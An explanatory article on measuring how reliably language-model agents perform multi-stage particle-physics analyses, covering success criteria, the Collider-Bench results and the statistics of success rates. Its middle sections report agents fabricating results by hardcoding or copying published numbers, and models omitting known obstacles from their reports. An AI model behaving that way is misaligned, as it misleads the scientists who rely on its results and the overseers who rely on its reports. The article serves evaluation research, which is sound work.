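# Measuring how reliably language-model agents carry out multi-stage scientific analyses

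## How an agent carries out a scientific analysis, and what reliability means

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to do a job in many steps. It writes code, runs it, and uses the output to choose its next step. Scientists now give such agents whole data analyses, from the raw files to the final estimate. An agent given the same data and instructions twice may finish only once, or finish both times with different answers. Measuring its reliability means finding out how often it gets an analysis right and how much its attempts differ.

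Particle physics is a good field for studying how reliably agents carry out scientific analyses. Its analyses are long, and some of its data are public. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) also point out in *HEPTABench* that physicists have built many agents for it.

### The model, the loop and the scaffold

Large language models are systems that learn from vast amounts of text to understand and generate human language (Dakan and Feller, 2025). They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampling rule picks one. The AI company Anthropic defines temperature as the setting that controls how random the predictions are. At a low temperature the rule nearly always picks the most likely token; at a higher one it picks others more often. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) write in *Reining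 in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* that, because of this sampling, a fixed model with a fixed prompt gives a distribution of outcomes rather than a single outcome.

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts on files and programs through tool calls, which are structured outputs that name a program and the arguments to pass to it. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model reads next. One cycle of generating, executing and reading back is a turn. An agent differs from a chat window because it runs an agent loop, a series of turns that continues until the model stops or reaches a limit.

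The scaffold is all the software around the model, including prompts, tools, memory, rules for retrying, and control over the order of the work. Many physicists call most of this the "harness" and use "scaffolding" for the prompts and files that a particular task starts with. The scaffold is separate from the model, and a change in either can change the results.

A pipeline is an analysis made of ordered stages, each with its own inputs and outputs. A task is one fixed problem with its data and instructions. A run, which some researchers call a "trial" or "session", is one independent attempt at the task from a fresh start. Evaluators score a run by comparing it with a reference solution, which is output that experts made or approved.

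### A pipeline for Higgs bosons that decay to two photons

Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, built a pipeline small enough to follow from end to end. It analyzes data on the Higgs boson, an unstable particle that physicists produce at CERN's proton collider, the Large Hadron Collider. A Higgs boson occasionally decays to two photons, but many other processes also produce photon pairs, so a single pair can't prove that a Higgs boson was there. Physicists can use the energies and directions of two photons to calculate the mass that a common parent would have had. For pairs from Higgs bosons, this mass clusters near 125 GeV (a unit of energy also used for mass), while the masses calculated for the other pairs spread smoothly above and below that value.

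The data come from ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors. In 2020, its collaboration publicly released a set of collisions from 2016, along with simulated Higgs events. The pipeline models a measurement of the cross-section, or how often the process occurs, but doesn't calculate the cross-section itself. Its goal is to maximize the expected significance, a measure of how clearly the Higgs signal should stand out from the background. The pipeline has five stages.

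1. Inspect the files. Particle physicists keep their data in the ROOT format, in which a file holds tables ("trees") with named columns ("branches"). The first stage writes a text summary of what the files contain, so that the agent has an overview of the data.
2. Convert them to arrays. A Python script reads the quantities that the prompt asks for, such as the momentum and direction of the leading photons, and saves them as numerical arrays.
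3. Select events. An event is the record of one collision. The script keeps events with two well-measured photons, each above 25 GeV, and a pair mass between 105 and 160 GeV. It also prepares two training samples. Simulated Higgs events stand for the signal. For the background the script takes real events in which at least one photon fails a strict identification test and the mass lies to one side of the Higgs peak.
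4. Separate signal from background. The script calls a function that the researchers supply. The function trains TabPFN, a ready-made classifier for tables of data, and gives every event a score for how much it resembles a Higgs decay. The photon momenta enter as fractions of the pair's mass, which keeps the classifier from simply learning the mass.
5. Set category boundaries. The script cuts the range of scores into categories, so that the events that look most like Higgs decays do not drown among the rest.

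The last stage involves a little mathematics. For a category with *s* expected signal events and *b* expected background events, the significance is

Z = √( 2 [ (s + b) ln(1 + s/b) − s ] ),

and the total over all categories is √(Z₁² + Z₂² + …). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample should hold 10 Higgs events and 100 background events. Z is then about 0.98. If a boundary splits the sample into one category with 8 Higgs and 20 background events and another with 2 and 80, the total rises to about 1.70, without any new data. The procedure tries every possible boundary on a grid of 1,000 values, keeps the best one, and repeats the search until the newest boundary improves the total by less than 5 percent.

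Snakemake, a workflow manager that scientists in many fields use, determines these stages and their order, rather than the agent. Its users write rules that each name some output files, the input files they depend on and the script that creates the outputs from the inputs. Snakemake works out from these rules what has to run first. The agent decides only how to carry out each stage, for which it has to produce a working script.

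A supervisor and a coder share that job. Both are calls to a language model, but they have different standing instructions and different access to the record of the run so far. The reference setup uses the same model for both, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with newer models. The supervisor reads the researchers' description of the task and writes instructions for the coder. The coder writes a Python script, and an execution engine runs it. If the script crashes, the supervisor gets the error message, the code and its own earlier instructions, and writes new instructions. The standard design allows three such corrections, and if the script still crashes, the run counts as a failure. If the script finishes, the supervisor reviews the output and either accepts it or asks for changes.

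A log from October 2025 records one run of the fifth stage, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as both supervisor and coder. The researchers' prompt gave the locations of the input files, three ready-made functions and the 5 percent stopping rule. The supervisor turned this into a numbered list of instructions, and the coder wrote a short script, which ran for a little over a minute. The script placed boundaries at 0.864, 0.978 and 0.117, then stopped because the third had improved the significance by only 4 percent. It produced no error message, and the supervisor accepted the result. The whole run took three calls to the model and less than two minutes.

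It still counted as a failure because the reference solution has one fewer boundary. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues attribute the difference to a starting value, the significance before any boundary is in place. The reference script records this value, but the agent's script did not. The prompt had asked for the significance after each added boundary and had not mentioned the starting value.

The input files in that log came from the reference solution, not from the agent's own work on an earlier stage. Throughout the study, the researchers test each stage separately with correct inputs, so that a mistake in selecting events cannot affect the categories. A run here is therefore one attempt at one stage. In their largest set of runs, the researchers also merged the first three stages into a single data-preparation stage, which went wrong more often than the later ones.

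### Capability, reliability and reproducibility

A few months later, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave their agents far more freedom in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*. They started each analysis with a short prompt that stated what to measure and where the data were. Their scaffold, Just Furnish Context, runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which at the time used the model Claude Opus 4.8. The scaffold describes in general terms how particle physicists work and which conventions they follow, but provides no template for the particular analysis. The agents themselves choose the event selection, background treatment, sources of uncertainty and statistical method.

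An orchestrating agent assigns each phase of the analysis to new subagents. The phases are strategy, data exploration, processing, statistical inference, and the written report. Each phase must produce a document and pass a review by other agents before the next one starts. One reviewer sees only the physics prompt and the finished document, much as an outside referee would. Another checks the work against the list of conventions. A separate agent weighs their findings and can send the work back.

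Particle physicists usually keep the decisive part of their data hidden until the method is final, so that the result cannot influence their choices. The agents follow the same rule. They first work with expected results, then run the analysis on a random tenth of the hidden data. The system then halts for its only human review, in which a physicist approves the use of the full data, asks for changes or ends the analysis.

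The group produced six analyses this way. Five used archived data from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's earlier electron-positron collider, and one used public data from CMS, a general-purpose detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The CMS analysis looks for Higgs bosons that decay to tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. Its result agrees with the published one, but its uncertainty is nearly three times as large. One of the ALEPH analyses maps how sprays of particles split up, which, as far as the group knows, nobody had measured before in electron-positron collisions. The group calls the result a candidate measurement and asks others to check it.

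This is strong evidence that agents can do such work, but it does not show how often they would do it. Moreno and colleagues describe their analyses as "single-run demonstrations", list the randomness of the agents' output among the limitations, and leave it to future work to run the same prompt many times and measure the spread. They did repeat the CMS analysis with two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, once each. The three estimates of the Higgs signal differed, one of them was below zero, and all had large uncertainties. One run per model is not enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much would have appeared between two runs of the same model.

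Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all. One sound success shows that it can, but one failure does not show that it can't. Reliability is how often the agent succeeds, and how alike its runs are, across all the runs it would produce under the same conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a very capable system can be unreliable, and that a weaker one can be highly reliable within its limits. They also show that a success rate alone is an incomplete measure, because two agents with the same rate can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same few tasks, a user can learn to avoid giving it those tasks, but if it fails at random, the user has to check every result.

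An agent's runs can be consistent in their outcome (success or failure), the path the agent takes, or the resources it uses. How much the path matters depends on the purpose; an auditor will care about it more than someone who only wants the final number. An agent that fails every run is also perfectly consistent, so Menzo and colleagues, in the HEPTABench framework, interpret the average score and the spread together.

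Computational reproducibility is different from reliability, though the two are easy to confuse. An analysis is computationally reproducible if its saved code gives the same output when run again on the same data with the same software. Snakemake helps with this. But when the agent is run again, it writes new code, which may select different events or stop at a different boundary, even with the temperature set to zero. Moreno's group has published the code for its analyses, so other physicists can check whether the results follow from it, but they can't tell from it what the agents would write in another run.

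*HEP-Ex-Bench*, a benchmark that several of the same physicists published in November 2026, shows the difference. Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an agent one working session to develop an analysis. Then they freeze the code and run it on many simulated datasets, each with a different hidden truth, such as a Higgs boson with the wrong mass. This tests how well one piece of code holds up under changed conditions. To test the agent, they have to start new sessions and collect new code. Sessions with the same model and kind of prompt differed by more than the kinds of prompt did, and Novák and colleagues conclude that a single session is a poor measure of a setup.

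In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask that a reliability claim include a definition of failure, the conditions under which the system has to work, and documented evidence. The evidence holds only for the configuration that produced it, so a new model or prompt calls for new tests. Even defining failure is hard for scientific agents. The run with one boundary too many finished without an error, satisfied its supervisor and arguably followed the prompt. It counted as a failure only because the researchers required an exact match with their solution.

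## What counts as a successful stage or run

The Higgs run with one boundary too many would have counted as a success if Gendreau-Distler and colleagues had required only that the script finish. It would probably also have passed a 5 percent tolerance on the significance, because the extra boundary changed the total by only about 4 percent. A success rate can therefore be interpreted only alongside the rule that defines success.

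The usual rules are these, roughly from the loosest to the strictest:

1. The code ran to the end without an error.
2. The required output files exist.
3. The files have a valid structure, with the expected columns or bins and a number in each.
4. The values match a reference within a tolerance.
5. The values match the reference exactly.
6. The values trace back to a real computation on the right inputs.

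### How each rule can mislead

Each simulated event has a weight, which is the number of real events it stands for. A physicist who simulates 100,000 Higgs decays but expects only 500 in the data gives each a weight of 0.005. Suppose an agent's script looks for the weights under the wrong column name and uses zero when it finds nothing. The script doesn't crash, selects the right events and saves a file with the right bins, so the run satisfies the first three rules. But every bin holds zero, which makes the result worthless.

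A silent failure is a run that ends without an error but whose output is wrong or invented. One example is zero weights, which Gendreau-Distler and colleagues found among the failures in their own runs. A one-line test for zeros would catch this mistake without a reference solution, but someone has to think of the test beforehand, and it would miss weights that are ten times too large.

Invented data are harder to spot than zeros because they look far more plausible. Programmers often make up placeholder data to test a script before the real input is ready. An agent that can't open its input file may do the same, and generate random photon momenta under the right column names. The later stages then run without errors.

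Plots are also hard to check automatically. A program can easily check that an image file exists, but not that the image shows the right thing, so a file with empty axes can count as a finished plot. Requiring the plotted numbers as well helps, because a program can compare them with a reference.

Requiring an exact match catches nearly all of these mistakes. It suits stages with one right answer, such as counting the events above a fixed threshold, but not simulations, which draw random numbers. If about 10,000 simulated events pass a selection on average, the count in any one simulation will typically differ from that average by about 100. Requiring an exact match is also unfair to an analyst who makes a different but defensible choice, such as estimating the background from another sample.

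A tolerance allows for such differences, but it also accepts results whose errors cancel. If an agent's production rate is 25 percent too high and its selection wrongly drops 20 percent of the events, the total is exactly right. An agent that copies its numbers from the published paper also gets a perfect score under every rule except the last.

| Case | Runs and leaves valid files | Within tolerance | Exact match | Real computation |
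|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every event has zero weight | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Invented placeholder data | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Numbers copied from the publication | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two mistakes that cancel | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| A defensible different method | Yes | Often | No | Yes |

An evaluator has to check both whether a result is correct and whether the agent computed it. The run with zero weights did compute its zeros, though they are wrong, while the copied numbers are correct even though the agent computed nothing.

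### Collider-Bench

Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) checked both execution and correctness in *COLLIDER-BENCH*, a May 2026 benchmark of ten tasks taken from four searches for new particles by the CMS collaboration. They write that earlier work on agents in particle physics measured whether the agents could execute an analysis, not whether the result was correct. That is true of many demonstrations, but Gendreau-Distler and colleagues did compare each stage with a reference. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that Collider-Bench supplies the controlled, quantitative evaluation that their own single runs don't. This evaluation is possible only because the tasks have published answers, which a new measurement lacks.

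A search paper usually contains a prediction of how many events a hypothetical particle would add to each bin of a histogram. In Collider-Bench, the agent has to reproduce that prediction with public software. Physicists outside the big collaborations regularly do this as the first step of recasting, the procedure they use to test theories that the original paper didn't consider. One task concerns pairs of gluinos, hypothetical particles with an assumed mass of 1,750 GeV. The agent has to submit four numbers, one for each bin, along with the code, the simulation settings and a short report.

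To get those four numbers, the agent reads the paper and runs a chain of programs. MadGraph generates the collisions, Pythia turns the resulting quarks and gluons into sprays of observable particles, and Delphes simulates the detector's response. The agent then writes a script that applies the paper's selection, counts the surviving events, and scales the counts to the size of the real dataset. Delphes only approximates the collaboration's internal software, and the papers leave out details, so the agent can't match the published results exactly. Faroughy and colleagues therefore first had an expert, working with an agent, solve every task with the same programs. Without that step, they couldn't have known whether the agent or the software caused a failure.

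Six models each attempted every task three times. Each run began in a fresh workspace, with a 2.5-hour limit and 128 processor cores. The contents of the output file at the end of the run counted as the submission, even if the agent had written them as a provisional answer.

The main score is the relative L² distance between the predicted histogram and the reference,

d = √( Σₖ (ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σₖ yₖ² ),

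where *ŷₖ* is the agent's number for bin *k* and *yₖ* is the reference value. A perfect prediction has a distance of 0. A second score, the normalization error, compares only the totals *Ŷ* and *Y* over all bins:

δ = |Ŷ − Y| / Y.

Suppose the reference values in three bins are 100, 50 and 10, and the agent predicts 80, 55 and 10. The differences are −20, 5 and 0. Their squares add up to 425, and the squares of the reference values add up to 12,600, so the distance is √(425/12,600), or about 0.18. The predicted total is 145 and the reference total is 160, so the normalization error is 15/160, or about 0.09. The total looks better than the histogram because the surplus in the middle bin cancels part of the shortfall in the first. A prediction of 60, 90 and 10 would have exactly the right total but a distance of about 0.50.

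Large bins dominate the distance. An agent that gets the first two bins right and predicts nothing in the third has a distance of only 0.09. Faroughy and colleagues wanted this because small bins depend more on modeling details. But in many searches the small bins at high energy also contain the least background, so a physicist looking for new particles may care about them most.

The distance also has a maximum of 1 for underestimates, reached when a submission is all zeros, but no maximum for overestimates. A single run with a very large overestimate can therefore badly distort an average.

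Faroughy and colleagues separate successes from failures with a distance threshold of 0.33, the largest distance in a set of supervised reproductions in which a physicist directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They call the criterion "deliberately lenient", and it is lenient for the agents, but it also guarantees that the supervised work passes on every task. The supervised procedure included comparing the final numbers with the reference values and deciding whether a discrepancy pointed to a mistake. The unsupervised agents never saw those values, which must account for some of the gap between supervised and unsupervised results.

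The gap is still large. The table below summarizes the mean distances that Faroughy and colleagues published for each model and task. It also includes the distance for the shape alone, which they calculate by dividing each bin by the histogram's total before comparing, so an error in the overall scale does not affect it. In the three-bin example, the shape distance is 0.14.

| Model | Median distance over the tasks | Tasks with mean distance below 0.33 | Tasks with mean shape distance below 0.33 | Mean cost |
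|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.46 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $10.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.51 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $14.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | $7.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.90 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | $3.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.99 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | $0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 80 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | $1.09 |

GPT-5.5 had the best mean distance on six tasks and Opus 4.7 on the other four. On six of the ten tasks, no model's mean was below the threshold. Each mean covers three runs, so a model with a poor mean may still have had a good run, and a mean below 0.33 doesn't guarantee that all three passed. DeepSeek-V4's median of 0.99 is about the score for submitting zeros. Haiku's figure covers only eight tasks.

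Opus 4.7 cleared the threshold on seven tasks when judged by the shape of its histograms, but on only two when judged by its event counts. Only someone who doesn't need the counts would consider it fairly dependable. On one photon task, its histograms had a nearly perfect shape (mean distance 0.04) but were on average about twelve times too tall (mean distance 11.3 for the counts).

The expected number of events in a histogram bin is the size of the dataset, times the rate at which collisions produce the particle, times the probability of the relevant decay, times the fraction of simulated events that pass the selection and fall in that bin. One wrong factor throws off every bin alike. Faroughy and colleagues found agents that computed the production rate for the wrong process or the wrong mass, mixed two conventions, or obtained the rate but didn't apply it. They suggest a separate module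 to check this step. The code still runs despite these mistakes, and a histogram with the wrong scale looks fine in a plot.

All of this describes the models of spring 2026, and OpenAI for one has since replaced GPT-5.5 with much newer models.

### Fabricated results, and a language model as judge

The distance carries no information about where the numbers came from. The published values were within the agents' reach, in the papers themselves or in public databases, and the instructions forbade copying them. So after each run another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, examined the evidence and gave the run one of three flags:

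- PASSED means that the submitted values trace back to a genuine attempt at simulation and analysis, however poor the result.
- FAILED means that the agent submitted nothing that the benchmark could score, often because it gave up or ran out of time.
- FABRICATED means that the agent submitted numbers as if it had computed them, when no complete pipeline had produced them.

Across 364 runs, about twice the number in the main comparison, the judge returned PASSED for 87 percent, FAILED for 6 percent and FABRICATED for 6 percent. PASSED refers only to the origin of a run's results, so a run whose counts are twelve times too high can still receive it. The 87 percent therefore does not show that the agents are reliable, and even the best of them came close to the reference on only a few tasks.

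Fabrication depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 produced a submission that the benchmark could score in every judged run. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small and cheap model, accounted for most of the fabricated runs, and the judge flagged every one of its runs on two of the ten main tasks. DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4-mini accounted for smaller numbers. About 22 runs were fabricated in total (6 percent of 364). If the runs were divided evenly among the six models, Haiku fabricated at least 18 percent of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4-mini together fabricated at most 9 percent of theirs.

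Faroughy and colleagues describe agents that fabricated results by writing fixed numbers into the code as a fallback, or by drawing events from a made-up formula instead of running the simulation. In some runs the selection had kept no events, and the agent used the published values instead. Reporting zero events would have made the failure obvious, but the published values made the run look successful.

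Faroughy and colleagues' treatment of fabricated runs is open to criticism. They exclude these runs from the averages, on the grounds that the numbers don't reflect any pipeline the agent ran, but they include empty submissions with a distance of 1. An agent that submits a blank file therefore worsens its average, while one that is caught inventing numbers does not. If an agent fabricates two runs out of three and gets the third right, its accuracy is 100 percent if the evaluator drops the fabrications and 33 percent if they count as failures. The 33 percent figure is the relevant one for users, because they can't drop the fabricated runs.

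The judge can also make mistakes. It reads the submission, the files the agent left behind and a 50,000-character extract from the log, so it can miss a fabrication elsewhere in the log. It also sees the hidden reference values, but only to detect copying. If it finds that an agent computed the numbers but never wrote them to the output file, the benchmark scores the run on the recovered numbers. The score then reflects the quality of the physics more accurately, but it is a worse measure of whether the agent can finish the job.

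Faroughy and colleagues give no error rate for their judge, and with a rare event like fabrication even a small error rate matters. Let *f* be the true share of fabricated runs, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *q* the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is

r = s·f + q·(1 − f).

Suppose that 18 of the 364 runs (5 percent) were fabricated, and that the judge caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest. It would flag about 16 fabricated runs and 7 genuine ones, which also comes to 6 percent. That total would be close to the true share, but almost a third of the flagged runs would be genuine. If the judge never flagged a genuine run but caught only half of the fabricated ones, it would report 6 percent when the true share was 12 percent.

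Given *s* and *q*, one can solve for the true share, *f* = (*r* − *q*)/(*s* − *q*). To estimate *s* and *q*, experts would have to read a sample of runs without seeing the judge's flags, including runs the judge passed, because those contain the fabrications it missed. The error rates may also differ between models. Three of the six agents ran on Claude models, as did the judge, which might make it more lenient toward them or better at detecting their fabrications. Haiku received many flags, which is hard to reconcile with general leniency toward Claude models, but this doesn't show how the judge treats the stronger ones, whose fabrications might be more convincing.

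The same caution applies to a language model that reviews work during a run, such as the supervisor that accepted the extra boundary in the Higgs pipeline.

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

In one run that passed, Opus 4.7 noticed that its detector simulation was treating an invisible particle as a visible one, and it corrected the error. But the corrected simulation didn't finish in time, so the submitted numbers came from the broken version. They trace back to a real computation, but the agent had good reason to know that they were wrong. The run is an honest partial result if the agent's report says so, and a silent failure if it doesn't.

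In another test, Faroughy and colleagues removed Delphes, the detector simulator, and ran GPT-5.5 on the tasks again. The agent recognized that the program was missing and wrote a simplified substitute. This worked about as well as Delphes on several tasks, but the results were clearly worse on tasks from one of the photon searches. Such a substitute is reasonable if the user knows about it, but if the agent presents the result as the output of the standard software, it comes close to what the judge would call a fabrication.

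Recent evidence suggests that capable models leave such things out. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a page titled "Blocker Deception". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed much like their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to omit "known obstacles" when they reported on their work. The word "known" implies that the models had noticed the problems they left out.

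Mowshowitz isn't reassured by the similar scores on the other tests. He expects the challenges to grow and such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he sees an unchanged score as a sign of falling behind.

An agent that finds an input file missing can stop and tell the user, use a substitute and tell the user, or use a substitute and say nothing. A score based only on the final numbers can't distinguish the last two, and it ranks both above stopping if the substitute produces results close to the reference values. An evaluator can test for this by deliberately removing a file and checking whether the agent reports that it was missing.

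## Estimating success rates, and succeeding once versus every time

Once an evaluator has chosen a rule for success, every run counts as a success or a failure. The share of successes is an estimate of the agent's true success rate, which is the share it would reach over an unlimited number of runs under the same conditions. With few runs, this estimate can be far off. In one experiment with HEPTAPOD, a scaffold for particle physics, an agent succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. Its true success rate could be 0.7, but it could also be 0.5 or 0.85.

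### The error on a success rate

Call the true rate *p*, and score a run 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average score is then *p*. A success lies 1 − *p* above the average and a failure lies *p* below it, so the variance of a single score (its average squared distance from the average) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent runs add up, so the number of successes in *n* runs has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* gives the share of successes, and divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate:

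SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

If an agent's true success rate is 70 percent, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points. The agent has a 15 percent chance of succeeding in five or fewer runs, and another 15 percent chance of succeeding in nine or ten. Two groups could therefore test the same agent and report success rates of 50 and 90 percent without either making a mistake.

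Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated with a procedure whose intervals should contain the true value 95 percent of the time over many repeated experiments. The simplest procedure uses the observed share *p̂* in place of *p* in the standard error formula and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side of *p̂*. For 7 successes in 10 runs, this gives 0.42 to 0.98. This procedure works poorly for small samples, because the standard error then comes from a poor estimate of *p*.

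The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, gets around this problem. It contains every candidate value of *p* that is close enough to the observed share, judged by the standard error that this candidate would produce:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n ), with z = 1.96.

Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, the Wilson interval for its success rate extends from 0.40 to 0.89. Its true success rate could therefore be below one half or almost nine in ten.

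The number of runs needed for a 95 percent interval that reaches a distance *h* to either side is roughly

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / h².

At a success rate of 0.7, a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 10 points takes about 80 runs, and one with a half-width of 5 points takes about 320. Halving the half-width always takes four times as many runs. At Collider-Bench's limit of 2.5 hours per run, 320 runs of a single task could take 800 hours.

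### When every run succeeds

If an agent succeeds in all ten runs, *p̂* is 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0/10) = 0, and the simple interval shrinks to a single point. That interval rules out any chance of failure, even though an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 has an 11 percent chance of succeeding in all ten runs.

A Bayesian calculation gives a more sensible answer. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the first run. A common neutral choice is Beta(1,1), which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *c* successes in *n* runs, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *n* − *c*). Its mean is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and its standard deviation, which takes the place of the standard error, is

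√( (c + 1)(n − c + 1) / ( (n + 2)² (n + 3) ) ).

For 10 successes out of 10, the mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.077. The calculation amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, so the error can never be zero. The table below compares the 95 percent intervals.

| Result | Simple formula | Wilson | Beta(1,1) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.00 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
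| 7 of 10 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.78 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these procedures on simulated evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the simple formula for large samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 evaluations of each at four sample sizes from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95 percent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed data, also produced intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time at every sample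 size.

This test favors the Bayesian interval, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, including one in which most models perform well, and found that the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the simple one. For a single task, the choice between Wilson and Beta(1,1) hardly matters, and both take only a few lines of code.

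### Ten tasks run ten times

Most evaluations include several tasks, and runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. Ten runs on each of ten tasks therefore give 100 results but not 100 independent samples. If an agent has failed a hard task nine times, a tenth failure adds little information about how it would do on other tasks.

The variance of the results has two parts. The between-task variance *σ*b² measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task, and the within-task variance *σ*w² measures how much runs of the same task differ. The intraclass correlation is the between-task share of the total:

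ρ = σb² / (σb² + σw²).

It is 0 if the agent has the same success rate on every task, and 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails. With *n* tasks and *m* runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

σb²/n + σw²/(nm) = [ (σb² + σw²) / (nm) ] × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ].

The first bracket is the variance that *nm* independent samples would have, and the second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases that variance. With ten runs on each of ten tasks and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 runs carry about as much information as 100/3.7 ≈ 27 independent ones. More runs of the same ten tasks would add little, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 10/0.3 ≈ 33 independent runs, whereas running 100 different tasks once each would give 100.

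Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, draw the same conclusion for evaluators with a fixed budget. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. This advice applies to estimating the average over tasks, and measuring an agent's consistency on each task still requires repeated runs.

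The design effect applies when the tasks stand for a larger population, such as all analyses of a certain kind. A physicist who will run the same ten analyses every week has a narrower question, and for her the differences between tasks add no uncertainty, because the tasks will not change. Only the within-task variance matters. If the average success rate in the example is 0.7, the possible standard errors are these:

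| What the estimate describes | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Success on these same ten tasks | 0.038 | 7.5 points |
| Success on new tasks of the same kind | 0.088 | 17 points |
| Neither (all 100 runs treated as independent) | 0.046 | 9 points |

The independent formula makes the error too large for the fixed tasks and much too small for new ones.

Both mistakes appear in real data. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that ran 128 tasks eight times each across two sessions. The agent solved 10 tasks in all eight runs and 83 in none, so only the other 35 could change the total between sessions. The estimated standard error on these fixed tasks was 1.01 points per session, while the independent formula gives 1.75.

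*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case of the opposite mistake. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and models nearly always get a rule's questions all right or all wrong, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.9 and the design effect about 40. The confidence interval's half-width is 1.2 points if the questions are treated as independent, but 7.5 after correcting for the correlation, which is too wide to separate three leading models whose scores lie within one point of each other. Even a low correlation can matter. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of agents' memory with ten runs on each of 36 facts, a correlation of 0.077 raised the number of runs needed for one comparison from 97 per group to 164.

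Evaluators who repeat a whole benchmark only a few times have just two or three runs per task from which to estimate the within-task variance. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), with three repetitions of each task, treats the tasks as fixed and uses Student's *t* distribution to widen the intervals to allow for this. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design in physics, has three complete passes by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 0.316, 0.288 and 0.325 on the 16 design tasks. For all 26 tasks together, the 95 percent interval with the tasks held fixed is 0.305 to 0.326. That interval is for the average over many passes, so a single new pass could easily score outside it.

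When a few tasks stand for a larger population, correcting the standard error for clustering isn't enough. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from small samples were too narrow with or without this correction. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

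### How large the intraclass correlation is for agents

In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation on two question sets, mostly with 64 runs per question. GAIA questions require web browsing, calculation and other tools, while FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model setups. The value of 0.3 in the example above is at the low end for these agents. At 0.7, ten runs on each of ten tasks would give about as much information as 14 independent samples.

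One formula in the paper by Mustahsan and colleagues divides by the total number of runs, as if all of them were independent. For GPT-4o on GAIA's 53 easiest questions, it would give an interval with a half-width of 1.4 points. The published interval has a half-width of 8.7 points, which matches the result of treating the 53 question averages as the sample. The published intervals are therefore better to copy than the formula.

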